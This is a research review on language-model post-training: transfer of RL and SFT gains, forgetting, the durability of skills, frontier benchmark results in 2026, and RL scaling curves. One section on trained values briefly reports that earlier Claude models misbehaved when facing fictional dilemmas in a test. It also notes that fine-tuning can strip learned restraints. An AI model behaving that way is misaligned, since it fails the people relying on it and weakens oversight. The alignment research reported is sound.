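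Transfer also depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in the other subjects, a small but statistically significant transfer. During a longer run on the first model, the gap between the gains in mathematics and in other subjects grew and then levelled off.

There is fair evidence that gains carry over between mathematics and programming. But they can fail to carry over even within mathematics, as OMEGA found for problems that needed an unfamiliar method. There is little evidence that these gains extend to law or medicine. A small model may lack the necessary medical knowledge, and training it with rewards for correct proofs won't add that knowledge.

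### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic card game and on navigating real-world scenes. After SFT, the model did well on tasks like those in training but poorly on unfamiliar versions. Reinforcement learning improved its results on both, but the model first needed some SFT to follow instructions and keep to a stable output format.

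According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks, whereas SFT often made models worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning. *MEM1* (2025) reports a starker contrast for agents that answer several questions in one session. The reinforcement learning version was trained on two questions at a time, and the SFT version on one, two and three. With 16 questions, the reinforcement learning version averaged 1.9 correct answers and the SFT version got none right.

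Later work disputes whether these comparisons were fair to SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' SFT examples contained no long chains of thought, and that the mathematics study trained for a relatively short time. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is different from whether it gains new ones.

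Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning tasks, including science, planning and multilingual questions. GRPO raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem raised it less, whether the answers came from a larger model or from the GRPO-trained model.

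But GRPO had used eight answers per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset in steps:

1. With as many correct answers as GRPO had seen, about 39,000, SFT came close to GRPO on the general tasks.
2. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match GRPO's total, brought SFT level with it. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful correct steps.
3. With the same total, but with 90% of the answers from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the larger one, SFT did better than GRPO.

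They think variety explains much of this. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often and more successfully in other subjects.

This is strong evidence against the slogan, because it shows that SFT can generalise if it has the right data. But the best SFT dataset came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT was passing on what reinforcement learning had found. Producing such data may still require reinforcement learning.

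Format also affects the scores. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after GRPO and 1.1% after SFT on the larger model's answers. A score of 1.1% almost certainly means the grader couldn't find an answer in most responses. Part of the apparent improvement in generalisation from reinforcement learning may therefore come from stating the answer clearly.

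### What post-training makes a model forget

Researchers have focused far more on how much earlier knowledge a stage of post-training destroys than on whether the gains from that stage survive the next one.

An average score is a poor measure of forgetting because gains on some questions can hide losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) instead compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. They measure forgetting as the share of answers that change from right to wrong, and improvement as the share that change from wrong to right.

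Guessing causes some of these changes. If a test has k options per question, and the model scores a₀ before training and a₁ after it, Harmon and colleagues estimate that chance turns this share of answers from right to wrong:

(1 − a₀) / (k − 1) · (1 − a₁)

The first factor estimates the share of answers that were lucky guesses before training, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer after training. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 15% of its answers have changed from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. Guessing would account for 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%, of answers changing from right to wrong, so corrected forgetting is 12% even though the overall score is the same.

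The correction is probably too small. It treats a lucky guess before training as unrelated to a wrong answer afterwards, but a model that guesses at a question before training will often guess at it again afterwards. In the example, a score of 70% implies that the model answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at the other 40%. If training changes nothing and the model guesses afresh, 0.4 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 7.5%, of its answers will change from right to wrong by chance. Real forgetting may therefore be lower than Harmon and colleagues estimate.

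Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than earlier research had led them to expect. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks, and classed forgetting as low if it affected under 10% of questions and high if it affected over 20%. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in questions about culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training on base models caused similar forgetting but brought larger gains in mathematics and logic. They attribute much of the improvement to better instruction-following, which would make that part elicitation of existing ability.

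The results were less regular when reasoning training started from a model that was already instruction-tuned. Training on small datasets changed scores little on most tests. Among models trained on large datasets, those trained on a broad mix of subjects forgot less than those trained narrowly on code. Some of the code models' losses were again due to format, because they answered with a number when the test required the letter of an option.

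Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, argue that knowledge is only part of what a model can lose. They trained seven instruction-tuned models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and specialist data from law or medicine. They then measured what each model could do when prompted well, how it behaved by default, and how reliably it carried out instructions. These are average changes after SFT on the legal mixture, relative to each model's own starting score:

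| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Shorter answers with fewer bullet points aren't necessarily worse, and Thede and colleagues accept that some changes are trade-offs. Other changes are harder to excuse, such as one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's 16.4% loss on multilingual tests after legal training. The same model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the loss.

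Preference training did less damage than SFT and repaired some of SFT's damage when it came afterwards. For the Llama models, the loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. This suggests that SFT had suppressed much of that ability without erasing it, although the models may have relearned it from the preference data. The differences between model families are less certain because all the models were trained with the same settings, which may have suited some better than others.

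Most attempts to prevent forgetting also reduced the new skill. Thede and colleagues tried averaging the trained weights with the original ones, and using small adapters to limit the size of the change. Both methods preserved more of the old abilities but reduced the gain in law.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning, but the finished models they compared differed in training data and duration. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a controlled comparison and found a large difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and compared models that had reached the same score on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the scores on six unrelated tests, while SFT lowered them considerably,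 most of all after training on mathematics.

They explain this by how far each method moves the model from where it started. Suppose a model gives right answer A to a problem 40% of the time, a differently worded right answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other half. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards A and B equally. If it eliminates the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of A and B, A rises to 80% and B to 20%. Each is twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence, averaged over the new model's answers, is ln 2, or 0.69. If the SFT examples contain only B, the model learns to give B every time. B becomes ten times as likely, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. Both models now score 100%, but the SFT model has changed more, so its performance on other tasks that use the same weights is more likely to drop.

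Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence in the other direction, averaging over the starting model's answers to the new task. In a small image-recognition network, this divergence predicted forgetting almost perfectly (R² of 0.96), whichever method they used. The fit was weaker in the language models (R² of 0.71).

The best evidence for their account comes from changing the SFT data. In the image task, several labels counted as correct for each picture. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. As in the experiments by Hou and colleagues, the source of the training answers mattered more than whether the method was SFT or reinforcement learning.

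According to Shenfeld and colleagues, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) offers the rival explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. They tested this by separating the effect of learning from wrong answers from that of training on the model's own answers. Methods that trained on the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model, with or without a penalty for wrong ones. This favours their own explanation, at least for models with 3 billion parameters and fairly narrow tasks.

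A method that stays close to the starting model may also be less able to teach it something new. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at equal scores on tasks that both methods could learn. If a skill requires answers the model would almost never write, training may have to move the model far from its starting point, and the advantage could shrink.

### Do the gains survive the next stage?

Few experiments teach a model a skill, train it on something unrelated, and then test the skill again. Tülu 3's MATH score dropped during preference training, which hints that later training can erode a skill, but the pipeline was not designed to test this.

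Sheikh (2026) designed an experiment for this purpose in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*. It starts from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solves about 95% of the test problems when made to reason before answering. Sheikh trained an adapter on the model's own correct solutions in three ways, each with the same number of updates, and then continued training the same adapter on data that didn't teach mathematics. The scores below are from tests that made the model reason first.

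| Reasoning training | At the end of it | After one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions | After 20 stronger updates on instructions | After 20 stronger updates on puzzles with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

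The three trained models were practically equal at first, but the one that had seen the same solutions repeatedly was much more fragile. The last row shows that repeating the problems did no harm as long as the solutions were new. The effect went in the same direction in further runs and in other models, although its size varied almost fivefold between runs.

The fragile model quickly regained its lost reasoning ability. After the stronger instruction training, five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap between it and the model that had seen each solution once. Twenty updates on texts that showed the format of reasoning but almost no mathematics worked just as well. So the later training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Starting a fresh adapter protected the fragile model during the pass through everyday instructions, but only partly during the stronger instruction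 training.

These scores measure an ability the base model already had. The reasoning training added the habit of using it, raising the share of answers in which the model reasoned without prompting from 39% to 100%. That habit was less durable than the table suggests. After the 20 stronger updates on instructions, none of the models that Sheikh checked still reasoned without prompting, including those that kept their full score when made to reason.

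Sheikh also tested a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit. The base model solved 0.2% of these problems. After SFT on worked solutions, the model that saw each solution once solved 66.3%, and the model that saw a few solutions repeatedly solved 37.9%. The 20 stronger updates on instructions wiped out the skill in every version. This is one artificial task, and Sheikh concludes that whether gains generally survive later training remains an open question. But the result is a reason to doubt that a newly created skill is more durable than one that training elicited.

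Ordinary fine-tuning can also stop a model from producing complete reasoning without lowering the score that developers watch. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning section. Two of the models stopped producing complete reasoning on chemistry questions altogether, while their chemistry scores rose to between 50% and 57%.

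The effect spread to mathematics in one of them, Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, it still reasoned properly in 60% of its answers and got 98% of those right. Its overall score was 80%, which implies that it got only about 53% of the rest right. The problems on which it skipped reasoning may have been harder, but it seems to have lost the habit of reasoning more than the ability. Twist and colleagues reduced the damage in most cases by leaving the empty reasoning section out of the training objective, so that training no longer reinforced skipping the reasoning.

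Gains seem to last better when later training also uses reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, trained models on five sequences of related kinds of puzzle. Later training lowered scores on the earlier puzzles by only 2.5 points on average. In one sequence of ten tasks, 82% of task pairs changed the weights in broadly compatible directions, so practice on one tended to help the other. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) also reports little forgetting when robot-control models learn a series of tasks through reinforcement learning.

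The models that learned one kind of puzzle at a time still reached only 88% of the score of models that trained on all of them together. Forgetting explains only part of that gap, because the models trained in sequence also learned each new task less well. Luo and colleagues closed the gap by mixing in earlier problems and having the current model answer them again. Reusing old answers didn't help, and in one sequence it gave a final score of 47.5%, compared with 49.9% with no earlier problems and 63.3% with new answers. New answers also worked better than old ones in Sheikh's experiment.

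The tasks in each of these sequences belong to one family. A model that keeps its skill at one puzzle while learning another might still lose it during months of training on customer service or law. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) measures learning, transfer and retention separately as a model practises on automatically generated tasks. It reports gains on an outside test over two rounds of practice in a programming language and one round with a text editor, but couldn't establish whether more rounds would continue to produce gains.

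### Trained values and behaviour

Post-training also tries to make models honest, careful and willing to accept human oversight. This differs from teaching a skill, because a model that has read enough fiction and philosophy can usually describe how an honest assistant would act. The hard part is getting it to act that way in situations its developers didn't foresee. Failures may also go unnoticed, because motives are harder to check automatically than arithmetic.

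*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that, in older versions of Anthropic's model Claude, some of this training carries over to very different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

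Mathematics models that do well only on familiar kinds of problem have the same weakness, but here a good score could give false reassurance about safety. The study also suggests that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than training the behaviour directly, at least on the models and tests it used.

The study shows that such broad transfer is possible, but not that it is common. Later fine-tuning can also easily remove some restraints learned in earlier training, even when nobody intends it to.

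## Frontier systems: what their results can show

Most controlled experiments on post-training use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because researchers need both the model from before the training and the one after it. Comparing the two is the most informative test, but outsiders can't run it on the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, because the companies sell access only to the finished model. To interpret a success by one of these models, readers also need to know how much search, software and human guidance went into it, and what it cost.

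### From one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks

METR, which tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

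Such growth doesn't require new skills. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 2% of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. If it made such mistakes 27 times less often on the same kinds of step, it would have an even chance of finishing a task of about 935 steps. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so a smaller improvement might be enough. In small models, this kind of reliability is RLVR's most consistent improvement, but a better base model would also make fewer mistakes.

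The gains are also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because no program can check the result. This unevenness fits the limited transfer seen in smaller models, although Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

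### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The agents worked without hints in ordinary scaffolds such as OpenAI's Codex, where they could run code and, in one version of the test, search the web. Each agent attempted each problem once per version.

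| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Cost per solved problem, with search | Output tokens per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.37 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $5.23 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $2.79 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $1.39 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 (at list prices) | 21 | 26 | $14.84 | 194,000 |

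Running GPT-6 Astra on its 50 problems cost $116.28 in total. The result can't come from picking the best of many runs, because there was only one run and the answers were hard to guess. It also doesn't depend on unusually long output. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much and solved 22 fewer problems, so longer reasoning can't explain the difference between these two models, though Ord thinks it accounts for most recent gains. DeepSeek's lower cost per solved problem is slightly misleading, because Astra also solved every problem that DeepSeek did, and the ones DeepSeek missed were presumably harder.

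The problems require known techniques rather than new ideas. In one, the agent has to find a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt it to four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically. A co-author of the original calculation needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues conclude from the small difference between the two versions of the test that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. That knowledge probably came mostly from pretraining, since rewards for correct answers supply few facts, and recall of facts hardly changed during Tülu 3's post-training. Reinforcement learning may have contributed more to carrying out the long calculation without errors, but confirming this would require testing the base model.

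Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. But Astra also disagreed with several of the experts' solutions, and when the experts checked, they found that Astra was right, so it can't have copied those answers from them.

The test also provides some evidence about persistence. The systems tested are finished products, so whatever skills they gained earlier in training have survived the rest of the developer's training. A customer's fine-tuning might still remove those skills.

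Longer research tasks cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, Astra at its highest effort setting averaged $26.91 and 1.73 hours per task. The median cost was $15.24, but one run in twenty cost more than $90. These are costs per attempt, so if one attempt in four succeeded, a success would cost about $108 on average.

### Proofs that nobody had found

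Chandra and colleagues also list famous mathematical problems that AI agents solved in 2026, in some cases when prompted by people with no formal mathematical expertise. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

Software can help a model even when people don't. Chandra and colleagues note that scaffolds built for scientific work have had success in mathematics, but their own physics test used ordinary consumer scaffolds. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts the system made or how much anyone guided it.

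Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have recalled leaked solutions, as they might have on tests such as MATH500. They could still have recalled the techniques used in the proofs, and a success doesn't show whether the model learned to combine them in pretraining or post-training.

Search makes the question harder, because a system that can check its own candidate proofs may find one that the model would write only once in a million attempts. A proof found after a long search therefore shows what the model and the system can do together, whereas Astra's single runs on the physics problems show how reliable it is. Blind sampling alone can't explain long proofs, though, because the odds of success fall with every decision a proof requires. The system must also recognise promising partial results, which is a substantial skill whichever stage of training it came from.

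The cost of such a proof is also hard to compare with $2.37 for a physics calculation. A fair cost per success would include failed runs, both on the same problem and on others.

A developer could learn much more by giving the base model the same scaffold and budget, then checking whether it ever finds the main idea of the proof. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, made a similar comparison between Qwen3-14B-Base and a version they had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Each model answered 240 questions 16 times, and a language model sorted the answers by strategy. The trained model used 2.66 strategies per question, fewer than the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

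Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model would never use those strategies. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model usually solved fewer of the mathematics problems than the base model, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training raised coverage from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved.

### Base models are improving too

The progress of 2026 can't all be due to post-training, because base models also got better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on unseen samples of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

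*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

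These small differences add up over a long text. If the figures use natural logarithms and the same tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical passage of 100 tokens e^15, or about 3 million, times more likely. RLVR can only reward solutions that the model finds, so better pretraining could allow it to reward some solutions for the first time. The comparison is rough because a new proof is much less predictable than ordinary code.

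It isn't clear how far to trust the sudden acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope may not last, but the improvement is real. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, makes only the more modest claim in the title, which doesn't depend on the exact slope.

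The same record suggests that post-training mattered more in earlier years. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This fits the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

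Many other things changed in 2024, so the timing alone is weak evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that the speed-up that year was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. It suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. Another possible explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI agents had begun to help with the research, but agents in 2024 were not good enough to explain OpenAI's.

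### Can the credit be divided?

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The reply includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He also objects to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on AI development on loss, since developers could game the measure and would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI itself says in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss. The two companies therefore agree about what loss leaves out but disagree about how useful the measure is despite that gap.

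In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how fast models improve without any fall in their base model's loss. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and predicted each one's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%) as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI had used only code.

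This doesn't mean that post-training created half of the progress. Some of the 6.9 points may come from longer reasoning at test time. Open models can also learn from the answers of stronger closed models, whose skill may have come from better pretraining at another company. Ivanov also doubts that the estimate applies to closed models.

Loss and capability also diverged in 2026, in the opposite direction from 2024. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither ECI nor MCI, an index that METR uses, shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If this is right, a model that predicts text better doesn't automatically solve problems better, and a good part of the difference lies in how well the model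 reasons at length.

Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Take an invented case with an old and a new base model, and an old and a new method of post-training:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20 | 35 |
| New base model | 30 | 60 |

Of the total gain of 40 points, pretraining accounts for 10 if the base model is changed first and 25 if the post-training is changed first. Post-training accounts for the remaining 30 or 15. The split depends on the order because each improvement increases the gain from the other, as in chess, where longer pretraining made additional reinforcement learning more productive. The table would still be far more informative than any public evidence about frontier models, and a developer could fill it in by applying its latest post-training to an older base model.

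Developers are reluctant to release such data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### Does reinforcement learning reach a ceiling?

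Better data exist on how gains grow with the computing spent on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study this, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the average share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

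R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

The middle of such a curve is easy to mistake for a straight line. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.

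| GPU-hours | Score on the curve | Straight line through the first three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 100,000 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6 | 72.7 |

Each tenfold increase up to 100,000 hours adds 16.4 points, but the next adds only 3.2. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both an S-curve and a straight line can approximate the same training process over a limited range. They also found that the accuracy of predictions from early training depends on the training data and the subject of the test. Khatri and colleagues' successful prediction covered only a doubling of computing, while OpenAI's computing for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

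The experiments suggest that the ceiling depends partly on the training method, not only on what the base model already knew. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61% with the same base model, so 52% had been a limit of the training method. Some other changes, such as the choice of training objective, also moved the ceiling, while many mainly affected how fast the model approached it. A method that led early in training could end up with a lower ceiling, so researchers who compare methods over short runs can choose the wrong one.

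The curve also applies only to a fixed model making several passes over a fixed set of training problems. Harder problems might raise the ceiling, since they widened coverage in some of the smaller experiments. A larger model did raise it, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the computing for reinforcement learning. Because the curve tracks average success on single answers, it can't show whether the range of problems the model can solve at all is growing or shrinking.

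A ceiling would matter for forecasts, because a developer near it would gain little from another tenfold increase in computing without a better base model, new training problems or a better method. But it would not make the existing gains less durable. A model that rises from 20% to 60% and then levels off keeps its 40-point gain unless later training reverses it.
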